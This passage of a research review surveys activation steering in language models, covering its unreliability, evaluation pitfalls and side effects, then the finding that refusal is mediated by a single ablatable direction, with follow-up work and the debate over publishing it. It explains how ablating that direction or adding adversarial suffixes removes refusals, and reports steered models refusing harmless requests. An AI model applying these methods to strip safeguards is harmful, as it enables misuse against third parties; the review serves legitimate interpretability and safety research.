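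All seven prompt types moved the average in the intended direction, but between 29% and 43% of the test samples moved the wrong way, depending on the prompt type. On individual datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%, and 50% is roughly the share expected from a vector unrelated to the behaviour. No prompt type was clearly best, even though they often produced very different vectors for the same behaviour. The cosine similarities between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means right angles.

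These percentages count every decrease in $m$, however small, including cases where the model becomes slightly less sure of the target answer but still gives it. The share of questions on which steering changed a right answer to a wrong one must therefore be smaller.

### Geometric predictors of failure

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis that went online in February 2026, looked for the cause in the activations used to make the vectors. Braun's first predictor is how well the differences from individual pairs of examples, $\Delta_i$, agree with their average, the steering vector $s$:

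$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Delta_i \cdot s}{\lVert \Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert s\rVert}$$

If two pairs have differences of (3, 4) and (3, −4), the average is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 3/5 = 0.6 with it. Steering with this average moves activations only along the first coordinate, even though each pair differs more along the second, where the two differences have opposite signs.

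The second predictor is how well the examples with and without the behaviour separate along the line through their two averages. Braun measures the distance between the averages relative to the spread of each group:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

If the averages are 1 and −1 and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5, then $d' = 4$ and the groups barely overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, then $d' = 1$ and, assuming bell-shaped distributions, about 16% of the examples without the behaviour lie beyond the average of those with it.

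Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement and higher $d'$ were both associated with larger average effects and fewer samples moving the wrong way. This is useful because researchers can compute agreement and $d'$ before steering. Collecting more examples probably wouldn't fix a bad vector, since for most datasets 150 pairs gave nearly the same direction as 500.

Braun concludes that a single fixed vector is too simple for some behaviours. The results fit that conclusion, but they would also fit a dataset that puts several different behaviours under one label. Braun also used standard classifiers to fit other lines through the activations, and these separated the two groups almost completely, even for behaviours that steered badly. But Braun fitted and checked the lines on the same 1,000 activations, each with 4,096 coordinates. With so many coordinates, some line will separate almost any two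 groups of that size, even if the labels are random, so the separation doesn't show that the model represents these behaviours cleanly along another direction.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no relationship between separation and steering success across 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B (correlation −0.045). They measured separation as the gap between positive and negative examples, without dividing by the spread, and had GPT-4.1 rate free text instead of comparing answer letters. This result and Braun's can both be right, but Braun's predictors may not carry over to free text.

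### From multiple choice to free text

People who steer a chat model usually want to change what it writes, and a multiple-choice test may not measure that well. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) proposes four properties that an evaluation should have and gives an example of what can go wrong when most of them are missing.

Steering vectors should be evaluated on open-ended text. With a vector for corrigibility added, Llama 2 7B Chat chose "Yes, I authorize this change" when asked to pick between two answers about adopting a more formal tone. When asked the same thing without the options, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation.

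A test of a steering vector should also take account of the model's confidence in its words. Pres and colleagues added a vector for short-sightedness and had the model complete a sentence about whether to take a car now or wait for a better one. The model chose to wait, which made the vector look ineffective, but "latter" (the later car) and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, so another random draw could easily have gone the other way. Without the vector, words consistent with waiting had almost all the probability among the model's top ten words.

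Third, scores should be comparable across behaviours. Turner and colleagues counted wedding-related words, which works for weddings but has no equivalent for behaviours such as factual accuracy. Finally, the evaluation should compare the steered model with the unsteered one, especially on prompts where the unsteered model doesn't already behave as wanted.

Pres and colleagues built a test with all four properties. They took 50 open-ended prompts from the CAA paper and had GPT-4 write two continuations for each, one showing the behaviour and one opposing it. They then measured how much steering changed the likelihood of each continuation, on a rescaled logarithmic scale. On the half of the continuations where the unsteered model's preference was weakest, Li and colleagues' truthfulness intervention raised the likelihood of true continuations by 0.06 and lowered that of false ones by 0.07.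 Subtracting the CAA hallucination vector also lowered the likelihood of false continuations by 0.07, but raised that of true ones by only 0.02.

The other CAA vectors did worse. The short-sightedness vector lowered opposing continuations by 0.05 but also lowered short-sighted ones by 0.03. A single score for the gap between them would have shown an improvement, even though steering had made the short-sighted text less likely. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that the test is limited because GPT-4 wrote the continuations, and Llama 2 might never write anything like them.

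### Other steering methods on 36 models

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) re-tested three other methods that, like CAA, were first published with results on a few models. They used up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

One of them, DoLa, adjusts the model's word probabilities instead of adding a vector. It favours words whose probability grows between an earlier layer and the final one. The original paper reported results only for the first LLaMA family. Da Silva and colleagues tested ten models on TruthfulQA and searched for the best settings for each. Accuracy on questions with one correct option rose from 26% to 32% for LLaMA 7B and from 23% to 26% for Pythia 6.9B. It stayed the same for five of the other models and fell for three, including a drop from 44% to 39% for Qwen 2 72B.

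Some of DoLa's original gain also came from a scoring error. The calculation treated DoLa's scores as log probabilities without normalising them, which could favour an answer because of its length. On a second TruthfulQA measure, LLaMA 7B had appeared to improve from 0.41 to 0.64, but with the correction it reached 0.52.

DoLa assumes that a model's preference for correct answers builds gradually, so that it is stronger in later layers than in early ones. Da Silva and colleagues found that correct and incorrect answers both began to gain probability at the same layer. Comparing with an earlier layer therefore does little to show which answer is true.

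The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, are meant to replace the examples in a prompt. A researcher shows the model several word pairs, such as English words and their French translations, and extracts a vector from its activations. Inserting that vector should make the model translate a new word without examples. Da Silva and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses and capital cities, and tried every layer. Results varied greatly between models, and some model families showed no improvement or got worse even after extensive tuning.

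This seems to conflict with Tan and colleagues' finding that the dataset matters more than the model. But the methods differ, and Tan and colleagues compared only four models. Their correlations also describe whether models rank behaviours in the same order, and two models can agree on the order while one responds much more weakly to every behaviour.

### Whether the vector does what its label says

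Even a reliable effect may have little to do with the concept the vector is named after. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared a CAA vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B with 320 random directions on 128 questions. Researchers usually give random vectors the same length as the real one, but some directions disturb a model more than others at the same length. Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted each vector's strength until it changed the model's word probabilities on unrelated prompts by about the same amount.

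The real vector raised the score by 4.23, more than any random direction did. The random directions still raised it by 1.12 on average, about a quarter as much. A random direction is as likely to be drawn as its exact opposite, so effects that depend on which way a vector points should roughly cancel in this average. The 1.12 therefore suggests that disturbing the model in almost any direction makes it somewhat less sycophantic on this test.

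Luo and colleagues also made 320 control vectors from the original pairs of examples after randomly reversing the difference in each pair. Four of these beat the real vector, enough for it to fail the strict 1% significance test they had set in advance. This is weaker evidence against the real vector than it seems, because some of the controls were still similar to it. A quarter had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector, and the four that beat it were all above 0.8.

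The 960 control vectors also included a third set drawn from the main directions of variation in the activations. Across all 960, vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the real vector produced 73% of the full effect. Reversing the real vector changed the score by −3.90, so direction clearly matters. But many quite different directions work nearly as well, and beating random vectors isn't enough to show that a researcher has found *the* sycophancy direction.

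A steering vector meant to reduce sycophancy might simply make the model contradict people. To check, Luo and colleagues took 64 facts and wrote two prompts for each, one in which the user states a wrong answer and one in which the user is right. They tested Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite with two scoring methods each. When the user was wrong, steering improved the score in all four combinations of model and scoring method. When the user was right, it lowered the score in three of the four. *Playing Devil's Advocate* reports the same problem with CAA.

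The conclusion about each model changed when human raters scored its free text. The method made DeepSeek state the correct fact 17 percentage points more often when the user was wrong, with no loss when the user was right, but it improved Qwen by less than 2 points. On a new set of 1,024 fact-checking questions, the method didn't reliably improve accuracy in DeepSeek, Qwen or Gemma 3 27B.

A vector that makes the model continue in French did pass all the controls in both Qwen and DeepSeek. Nearly all the evidence against CAA vectors concerns one behaviour at one layer per model, so other CAA vectors could do better or worse.

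### Side effects

Stronger steering tends to damage the text. Bas and Novak found that ratings of the target trait rose with steering strength and then fell, while coherence and relevance dropped throughout. Steering averaged 49 out of 100 for coherence across their trials, compared with about 88 for prompting. A well-chosen strength may do better than these averages suggest.

How well steering worked depended heavily on the type of behaviour. Steering scored slightly higher than a prompt on the same model for personality traits (90.8 to 87.9), but much lower for imitating public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 to 89.1). Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a tendency but can't supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person. Another possibility is that a vector from ten prompts is too crude for that.

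*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 2B and 9B with up to 500 concepts. It measured how strongly the outputs expressed each concept, as well as fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks, among other things. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt baseline without causing more side effects overall. Some had beaten prompting on AxBench, an earlier benchmark that covers fewer side effects.

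The table shows four of the methods on the 2B model. Language models scored each reply from 0 to 2, and the figures are changes in score from the unsteered model. The second number in each cell is for prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, although the interventions were made or trained in English. A-PSR is a trained method that varies a vector's strength from token to token.

| Method | Concept gained (English / other) | Relevance lost (English / other) | Fluency lost (English / other) |
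|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

Difference-in-means, the simplest method and the one behind most refusal research, did worse than a prompt in every column. Yang and colleagues used layer 20 on both models for every single-layer method, which may not suit all the methods equally. The concepts came from a list of features found inside Gemma, so the ranking might not hold for a behaviour such as refusal.

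Steering can also change behaviours other than the intended one. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering each of about 50 behaviours affected 66 others in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They used steering strengths that left the text intact and had another model rate about 128,000 replies per steered model. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and measured behaviours showed a statistically significant side effect. These effects typically changed the ratings by 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with about 0.007 for random directions.

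That last figure is hard to reconcile with the sizeable effects of random vectors on sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. Luo and colleagues strengthened their random vectors until the vectors disturbed the model as much as the real one did, and they measured small shifts between fixed answers. Both choices could explain the difference.

About 64% of the variation in side effects followed one trade-off, between longer, more elaborate answers and short ones. But the effects weren't always mutual. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosine similarity can't predict this difference because it is symmetric, and even the best version of it explained at most 23% of the variation. Similarity to the refusal direction also failed to predict how much a vector would affect refusal, so a low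 value doesn't show that a vector is safe to use.

Ong and colleagues therefore tried to forecast side effects from ordinary, unsteered text. They fitted a matrix $W$ that predicts activations at a later layer from those at the steering layer, and a probe $r_j$ that detects behaviour $j$ at the later layer. The predicted effect of steering vector $v_i$ on behaviour $j$ is

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

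Among the 10% of cases with the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the direction of change right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. It predicted the size of the change less accurately than a guess based only on which behaviours tend to change a lot. The forecasts could help someone decide what to test, but they are too inaccurate to replace testing. The ratings are also uncertain, since human raters confirmed the judge's ordering on only four of fifteen main behaviours.

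### Where steering holds up

Despite these failures, steering vectors that worked well with the original prompts usually still worked well when Tan and colleagues added instructions to show or avoid the behaviour, though the effects were weaker on average. The rank correlation between steerability with the original and changed prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Yang and colleagues found similar results for the target concept in other languages, but most methods damaged relevance and fluency more in those languages.

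Tan and colleagues found that vectors transferred somewhat less well when the new prompt changed how the unsteered model behaved. The correlation was weak, but it points to a problem, because people usually want to steer a model that isn't already doing what they want.

Defenders of steering can also argue that refusal is one of the more steerable behaviours. Their best support is Arditi and colleagues' finding that adding or removing a single direction changed refusal in thirteen chat models. The broad comparisons don't settle the question, since none of Tan and colleagues' 40 datasets measures refusal. In the CAA results for Llama 2 13B Chat, refusal ranked fourth of seven behaviours by the gap between adding and subtracting the vector, but those vectors came from answer letters rather than from harmful and harmless requests. Zou and colleagues' harmfulness direction separated such requests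 well, which is a reason to expect good steering if Braun's predictors apply here.

### Controls for a steering study

The failures above suggest a fairly short list of controls:

- Random vectors, adjusted to disturb unrelated text as much as the real vector does. Without them, Luo and colleagues would have credited the sycophancy vector with an effect that random directions could partly reproduce.
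- A prompt that asks for the same behaviour. On Gemma 2 2B, a prompt produced three times as much of the target concept as difference-in-means and did less damage.
- The effect on each sample, including the share that moved the wrong way and, for multiple-choice questions, separate results for each answer position. Braun and colleagues' averages were positive for every prompt type, even though about a third of the samples moved backwards.
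- Coherence and relevance in free text, at every strength tested. Bas and Novak's steered models often lost track of the question, which a test that only reads answer letters can't detect.
- Loss of other capabilities, measured on more than one benchmark. Yang and colleagues found that the ranking of methods changed with the side effect they measured. The tests should also include cases where the original behaviour was correct, such as agreeing with a user who is right.
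- Models from several families. DoLa improved TruthfulQA accuracy on the first LLaMA model, but on only one of the nine others that Da Silva and colleagues tried.

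## The refusal direction found in thirteen chat models

The best evidence that refusal is easier to steer than most behaviours comes from Arditi and colleagues. They first tried to find the refusal circuit, the particular attention heads and neurons that turn a harmful request into a refusal. Researchers usually search for a circuit by copying one component's output from one run of the model into another and checking whether the reply changes. According to an April 2024 preview of the paper, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, this method gave them a rough outline of a circuit but not much insight into refusal.

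Chat models meet most harmful requests with much the same refusal, however varied the requests are. Arditi and colleagues then asked whether these requests all raise one quantity partway through the layers, and whether a high value makes the model refuse whatever the topic. If so, erasing the quantity should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. The full paper, published at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, reports both tests.

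### Why the claim needed many models

| Family | Developer | Sizes (billions) | Safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alibaba | 1.8, 7, 14, 72 | Imitating example replies |
| Yi | 01.AI, a Chinese start-up | 6, 34 | Imitating example replies |
| Gemma | Google | 2, 7 | Preference optimisation |
| Llama 2 | Meta | 7, 13, 70 | Preference optimisation |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 8, 70 | Preference optimisation |

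A result from only one of these models could be a quirk of its training data or chat template. DoLa's uneven results show how easily that happens. The thirteen models cover both kinds of safety training and a fortyfold range of sizes, which makes a quirk much less likely. Both tests involve changing activations, so Arditi and colleagues couldn't run them on GPT-4 or Claude. Before the summer of 2023, outsiders would have struggled to put together a comparable set of safety-trained models.

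The results from the thirteen models aren't fully independent, because models in the same family share most of their training data and methods, and Meta made five of the thirteen. The families may also have learned from each other or from the same source, since the web already contained a lot of text written by ChatGPT, including its refusals, when companies trained these models. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post from September 2024, includes the first LLaMA model for this reason, as its training data predates ChatGPT.

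For each model, Arditi and colleagues computed the difference-in-means from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The averages differ from layer to layer, so this gave many candidate directions. They chose one using another 32 instructions of each kind, and used separate requests for the final tests.

The set of harmful instructions included some harmless entries. It came from several public collections, and a reader who went through one of them, AdvBench, found entries such as advice to be careful on public Wi-Fi. A few of these would move the harmful average slightly towards the harmless one. That mostly shortens the difference vector without changing its direction much, so it's unlikely to have produced the results.

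### Who did the work

Arditi and Obeso ran all the experiments in the preview. Arditi had no institution at the time, and Obeso was at ETH Zurich. The other authors included researchers from ETH Zurich, the University of Maryland and MIT. None of them worked for Alibaba, 01.AI or Meta, which made eleven of the thirteen models, and they didn't need those companies' cooperation.

Open weights let two junior researchers do this work without any company's permission, but they relied on guidance from people inside AI companies who had done similar research. The project began in a mentoring programme under Nina Panickssery, who had led the CAA work and was at Anthropic when the refusal paper appeared. It continued under Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind in MATS, a larger programme that trains new AI safety researchers.

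### Two tests and two scores

Arditi and colleagues tested whether the direction is necessary for refusal by ablating it while each model responded to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. JailbreakBench is a public test set that covers ten categories, including malware, fraud, disinformation and invasion of privacy. They then tested whether the direction is sufficient by adding it while each model responded to 100 harmless requests from Alpaca.

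They scored the replies in two ways. The refusal score is 1 if a reply contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI assistant", and 0 otherwise. The safety score comes from Llama Guard 2, an open-weight classifier from Meta that labels a reply safe or unsafe. It is 1 for a safe reply and 0 for an unsafe one. Neither score is reliable alone, as some typical replies to a harmful request show:

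| Reply to a harmful request | Refusal score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Declines with a stock phrase | 1 | 1 |
| Declines in unusual words | 0 | 1 |
| Produces gibberish | 0 | 1 |
| Apologises, then gives the harmful content | 1 | 0 |
| Gives the harmful content | 0 | 0 |

Phrase matching misses refusals in unfamiliar wording and can't distinguish a model that complies from one that has broken down. The classifier, Llama Guard 2, rates a polite refusal and a string of nonsense as equally safe. When both scores fall, though, the model is probably producing coherent harmful text. Llama Guard 2 also makes mistakes, so small differences between models don't mean much.

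To test whether the direction is necessary for refusal, Arditi and colleagues ablated it, and both scores fell sharply in all thirteen models. Damage to the model probably doesn't explain the drop, partly because the safety score fell too and partly because ablation removes so little of each activation. In Llama 2 7B, a randomly chosen direction carries on average 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length. The refusal direction carries more than that on harmful requests, but ablation leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers also report minimal effects on the models' other capabilities.

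Ablation sets the component along the refusal direction to zero. In *All of Andy Arditi's Comments + Replies*, Arditi explains that this component is already close to zero for most harmless requests, while it is large and positive for harmful ones. Ablation therefore gives a harmful request roughly the same value as a harmless one. This makes it a fairly clean test, since later layers receive a value that is common in ordinary use.

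Some refusals survived, 2–7% according to a reader of the preview, who asked whether they shared another direction. With 100 requests per model, that is only two to seven replies per model, too few to look for a second mechanism. Each category also has only about ten requests, so the average could easily hide a kind of refusal that works differently.

To test whether the direction was sufficient to cause refusal, the researchers added it, and the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B declined to describe the benefits of yoga. In the preview's examples, it also declined to list five books about machine learning, saying this "would be unethical and potentially harmful", and warned that gamification in education can be addictive.

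Zou and colleagues' harmfulness vector and the CAA refusal vector had much weaker effects on free text. When a reader asked Arditi's team about the gap between their result and Zou's on Vicuna, they replied that their intervention was fairly strong. Their better result may therefore be partly due to a stronger intervention as well as a better direction.

Gemma's refusals are fluent and on topic, so the added vector wasn't just scrambling its output. One reader asked whether the vector represents how unethical a request is, or whether it only triggers a refusal and the model then makes up a reason. The refusal text can't settle this, because Gemma learned from refusals that came with ethical explanations and might supply one for yoga even if nothing inside it had rated yoga as harmful.

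### What "mediated by a single direction" means

A mediator is a step through which a cause produces its effect. Here, a harmful request raises the component along the refusal direction, and the raised component leads the model to refuse. If the request can no longer raise the component, the refusal mostly disappears, and if something else raises it, the model refuses even without a harmful request. This is a stronger claim than Zou and colleagues' earlier finding that harmful and harmless requests look different inside Vicuna.

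The preview also plots the activations along the axes on which they vary most, and the harmful and harmless groups separate along the first axis alone. This is much weaker evidence that refusal is one-dimensional than the interventions provide, although the preview calls it strong. Activations from two distinct groups will often vary most along the line between the groups, however the model later uses that information.

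"Single" means one direction for each model. The thirteen models don't share a direction, and models with activations of different lengths couldn't. Nor does the result show that the direction is the only one that would pass the tests. Suppose refusal depends only on the component $a$ along the true direction $\hat{r}$, and a researcher ablates a different unit vector $\hat{u}$, whose cosine similarity to $\hat{r}$ is $c$. If the rest of the activation is at right angles to $\hat{u}$, the component left along $\hat{r}$ is

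$$\hat{r} \cdot x' = a - c\,(ca) = a\,(1 - c^2)$$

At $c = 0.9$, only 19% of the component remains, which might be too little to cause a refusal. The two vectors are about 26 degrees apart, yet both could pass the necessity test. Arditi and colleagues concede something similar when they describe the paper as an existence proof and say that their way of finding the direction is probably not the best one.

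They also make no claim about what the direction represents. The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of changing it, and the underlying concept could be harm, danger or something with no simple name. They don't fully explain how the model computes the component from a request, or how later layers turn it into words. They had originally searched for a circuit to answer those questions, which remained open.

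The result doesn't show that safety training created the direction. *Base LLMs refuse too* found that base models refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for chat models, and both refused 3% of harmless ones. This contradicts a footnote in the preview that describes refusal as something models learn only in fine-tuning. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, chat training strengthened a mechanism already present in the base model, and a steering vector taken from the chat model could cause or prevent refusals in the base model. The first LLaMA model didn't fit this pattern. Copied ChatGPT refusals might explain why newer base models refuse so often, but a comparison with one older model is weak evidence.

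The tests also cover only refusals of harmful requests. A chat model may decline for other reasons, such as being unable to see an image, finding that a question makes no sense or claiming to have no personal opinions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such cases have their own directions, which the 2024 experiment wasn't designed to detect. Arditi and colleagues warn that their finding may not hold for untested models, especially larger ones, closed ones and those trained by later methods.

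### What happens to the direction during a jailbreak

Arditi and colleagues also used the refusal direction to study an adversarial suffix produced by someone else's jailbreak method. An adversarial suffix is a string of apparently meaningless text that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added after it. They measured how strongly the direction appeared in Qwen 1.8B at the end of the prompt, with and without such a suffix. The suffix kept the measurement low, close to its level for harmless requests, while random text of the same length did not.

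Arditi and colleagues traced part of this to attention. The attention heads that normally contribute most to the refusal direction take information from the harmful instruction. With the suffix present, those heads attended mostly to the suffix instead, so less information about the instruction reached the end of the prompt. This is a plausible account of why nonsense text can work, and outsiders could hardly have tested it through a chat window. But they tested only one suffix on the smallest of the thirteen models, and they don't present the result as a general explanation of jailbreaks.

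This result also seems to conflict with Zou and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks left Vicuna's harmfulness direction largely intact. Both groups got their directions by contrasting harmful with harmless instructions, but only the refusal direction tracked refusal under a jailbreak. The models and jailbreaks differed, which may explain the discrepancy. It is also possible that detecting harm and triggering refusal are separate steps in a model, and that the two methods picked up different steps.

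### The dispute over novelty and usefulness

The preview drew objections within days. Zou and a co-author argued that *Representation Engineering* had already shown the main result, and that a demonstration published with its code had bypassed refusal by reversing a direction. Arditi's team apologised for not citing the work and added a section on earlier research. They still maintained that their result was new, because the demonstration used one prompt on one model and did not appear in the earlier paper. Their evidence does seem new, though the idea seems less so, since several groups had already changed refusal by adding vectors by 2024. Arditi and colleagues showed that the effect was consistent across many requests and models and that the text stayed coherent.

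Other critics accepted that the result was new but doubted that it was useful, because people could already remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on a few harmful examples. One critic argued that someone who only wanted to remove refusals would probably end up fine-tuning. The preview didn't carefully compare its method with fine-tuning. On this view, the experiment was no evidence that interpretability techniques describe something real, because it hadn't beaten a well-tuned baseline at anything.

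The authors' reply was mainly about how researchers choose their examples. They argued that someone who searches a model for anything interpretable will find something, such as a feature that responds to Arabic text, but learn little about whether the method works on problems that matter. Developers had deliberately trained models to refuse, and many people cared about refusal before the project began. A supporter added that interpretability researchers can easily fool themselves with a neat explanation, and that changing a real system in a way the explanation predicts is a good check. The critic agreed that choosing an important topic made the result slightly better, but still wanted to see it beat the best existing methods under the same conditions.

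Both sides have a point, and they were partly judging different things. As engineering, the work needed a comparison with fine-tuning, though the published abstract claims only that its method is simpler and more efficient, not more effective. As a test of a mechanism, the work doesn't need to outperform fine-tuning. The hypothesis predicted the effects of removing and adding one direction, and both predictions held in thirteen models. Fine-tuning can change refusal just as much, but it changes many weights at once, so it reveals little about how the model was refusing before.

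A different complaint was that refusal isn't a serious alignment problem. One reader argued that a model that does what its user asks is behaving as intended, and that refusals mostly enforce company policy. The authors answered that the project was mainly interpretability research. They had little interest in whether a model swears, but thought refusals would matter once models could help people make biological weapons.

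### Whether publishing it was a mistake

The research shows that refusal training in open-weight models is easy to undo, which raises the question of whether to publish it. The preview argues that it created no new risk, because fine-tuning could already remove safeguards cheaply and the developers of all these models had also released base versions without safety training. The paper, however, acknowledges that the work slightly lowers the barrier to removing safeguards, but the authors hoped that evidence of how fragile safeguards are would help companies and governments decide whether to release the weights of more powerful models.

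Open models with modified safeguards have spread. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) drew on 8,608 repositories of such models. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported that one hosting site had more than 6,000 models using an adaptation of this research, up from about 600 in 2024.

Nanda later wrote under the preview that he had misjudged this. He had assumed that anyone who really wanted an altered model would fine-tune one, and that one such person could supply everyone else. But there was "real demand" for an easier method. He still thinks altered models would have been available without the paper, and that it affected research more than misuse.

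The growth in numbers can't show whether he is right. Many of the repositories may be near-copies, or models that people would otherwise have altered by fine-tuning, and a count of files doesn't show what anyone did with them. But the growth does weaken the argument that publication was harmless because the same thing was already possible. People who would never have used the harder method can use one that takes less skill, even if it lets them do nothing new.

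It is unclear whether the work had its promised benefit. Nanda says it probably made people more aware that open models' safeguards are fragile, but he doesn't know whether this changed any decision. Its influence on researchers is clearer, with more than 400 citations when he wrote. He reports that the paper inspired at least some research at every leading AI company, including a Meta paper on defending models against this kind of intervention.

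## Whether refusal is one direction or many

Arditi and colleagues could switch refusal on and off in thirteen chat models, using a single direction per model. Later researchers have disputed whether refusal is one direction, but they often treat three questions as one: how many directions someone needs to control refusal, how many different directions would work, and how many concepts those directions represent.

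A small example shows why the answers can differ. Suppose a model tracks two quantities, $a$ for how harmful a request is and $b$ for how much information is missing from it, and refuses whenever $a + b > 3$. A harmless, complete request is at (0, 0). Adding 4 to either quantity makes the model refuse, and so does adding 2 to both. So one direction is enough to cause refusal, infinitely many directions would work, and the model represents two concepts.

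Removing a direction is more selective. If a harmful request is at (4, 0), removing $a$ stops the refusal, while removing $b$ changes nothing. Removing the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ moves (4, 0) to (2, −2) and (0, 4) to (−2, 2). The coordinates of each point now add up to zero, so removing this one direction prevents both kinds of refusal.

### The zero point

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, kept the single direction but questioned the assumption that a component of zero along it means no refusal. Ablation relies on this assumption when it sets the component to zero. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, so its neutral point can be at a nonzero value.

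In the earlier worked example with $r = (3, 0, 4)$, the harmless average had a component of −1 along $\hat{r}$ and the harmful average had 4. Setting a harmful request's component to zero therefore stops short of the harmless average, by one-fifth of the distance between the two averages. Marshall and colleagues correct for this by putting back the harmless average's component, and then adding as much of $r$ as they want:

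$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r} + (\hat{r} \cdot \mu_{-})\,\hat{r} + \alpha r$$

Here $\mu_{-}$ is the harmless average. For $x = (2, 5, 1)$, plain ablation gave (0.8, 5, −0.6). The corrected version gives (0.2, 5, −1.4) at $\alpha = 0$, with a component of −1, and (3.2, 5, 2.6) at $\alpha = 1$, with a component of 4.

An error of one-fifth may not matter much, but if the two averages had components of 20 and 25, zero would be far from anything the model normally computes. Marshall and colleagues seem to have found such a case in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network that carries a running memory from token to token instead of using attention. Ablation made it write meaningless characters, while the corrected edit left its text readable. Arditi's observation that harmless requests already had components near zero would explain why plain ablation worked in the original thirteen models.

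Marshall and colleagues tested their method on ten open-weight models. When they only added a vector, the outcome still depended on the request, because harmful requests started closer to refusal. With the affine edit, $\alpha$ mostly determined whether the model refused. In Llama 3 8B, harmful and harmless requests behaved almost identically only when $\alpha$ went somewhat beyond the two averages. A more thorough method of erasing the concept didn't help and often made the results worse. The vector may be slightly wrong, or some information about refusal may survive elsewhere. Either way, the affine account corrects the single-direction account without contradicting it.

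### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions instead of computing them from averages. They started with a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. The search favoured a vector if adding more of it made refusal more likely and ablating it stopped refusals of harmful requests without changing replies to harmless ones. They tested models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

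The new directions had fewer side effects than the difference-in-means direction. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the new one lowered it only to 56.7. Across seven models, the drop was 40% smaller on average. The difference-in-means direction evidently includes something besides refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of directions that work. They define a concept cone as every combination of some perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ with weights that aren't negative:

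$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;\Big|\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

With two vectors, the cone is a quarter of a plane, and every direction in it has to control refusal. The weights can't be negative because the opposite of a refusal direction would weaken refusal.

To test a cone, the researchers drew 256 directions from it and ablated each one. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, though as the dimension rose, more of the sampled directions had little effect. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones, perhaps because their activations have more coordinates (5,120 in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B one). In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at four.

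These directions might all be approximations of one true direction. Under the assumptions in the previous section, ablating a vector whose cosine similarity to the true direction is $c$ leaves a fraction $1 - c^2$ of the component along the true direction. Even if the true direction ran through the middle of a four-dimensional cone, its cosine similarity with each edge would be only 0.5, so ablating an edge would leave 75% of that component. Approximation therefore explains the cone only if removing a quarter of the component is enough to stop a refusal.

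**Representational independence.** Perpendicular directions don't affect each other within a layer, because removing one leaves the component along the other unchanged. Later layers, however, compute their contributions from the altered activation. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means one, and ablating either made the other weaker in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter test. Directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent if, at every layer $l$,

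$$\cos(x^{(l)}, \lambda) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-\mu}, \lambda) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(x^{(l)}, \mu) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-\lambda}, \mu)$$

where $x^{(l)}_{-\mu}$ is the activation when the researcher ablates $\mu$ throughout the model. In words, removing one direction must not change how strongly the other appears anywhere.

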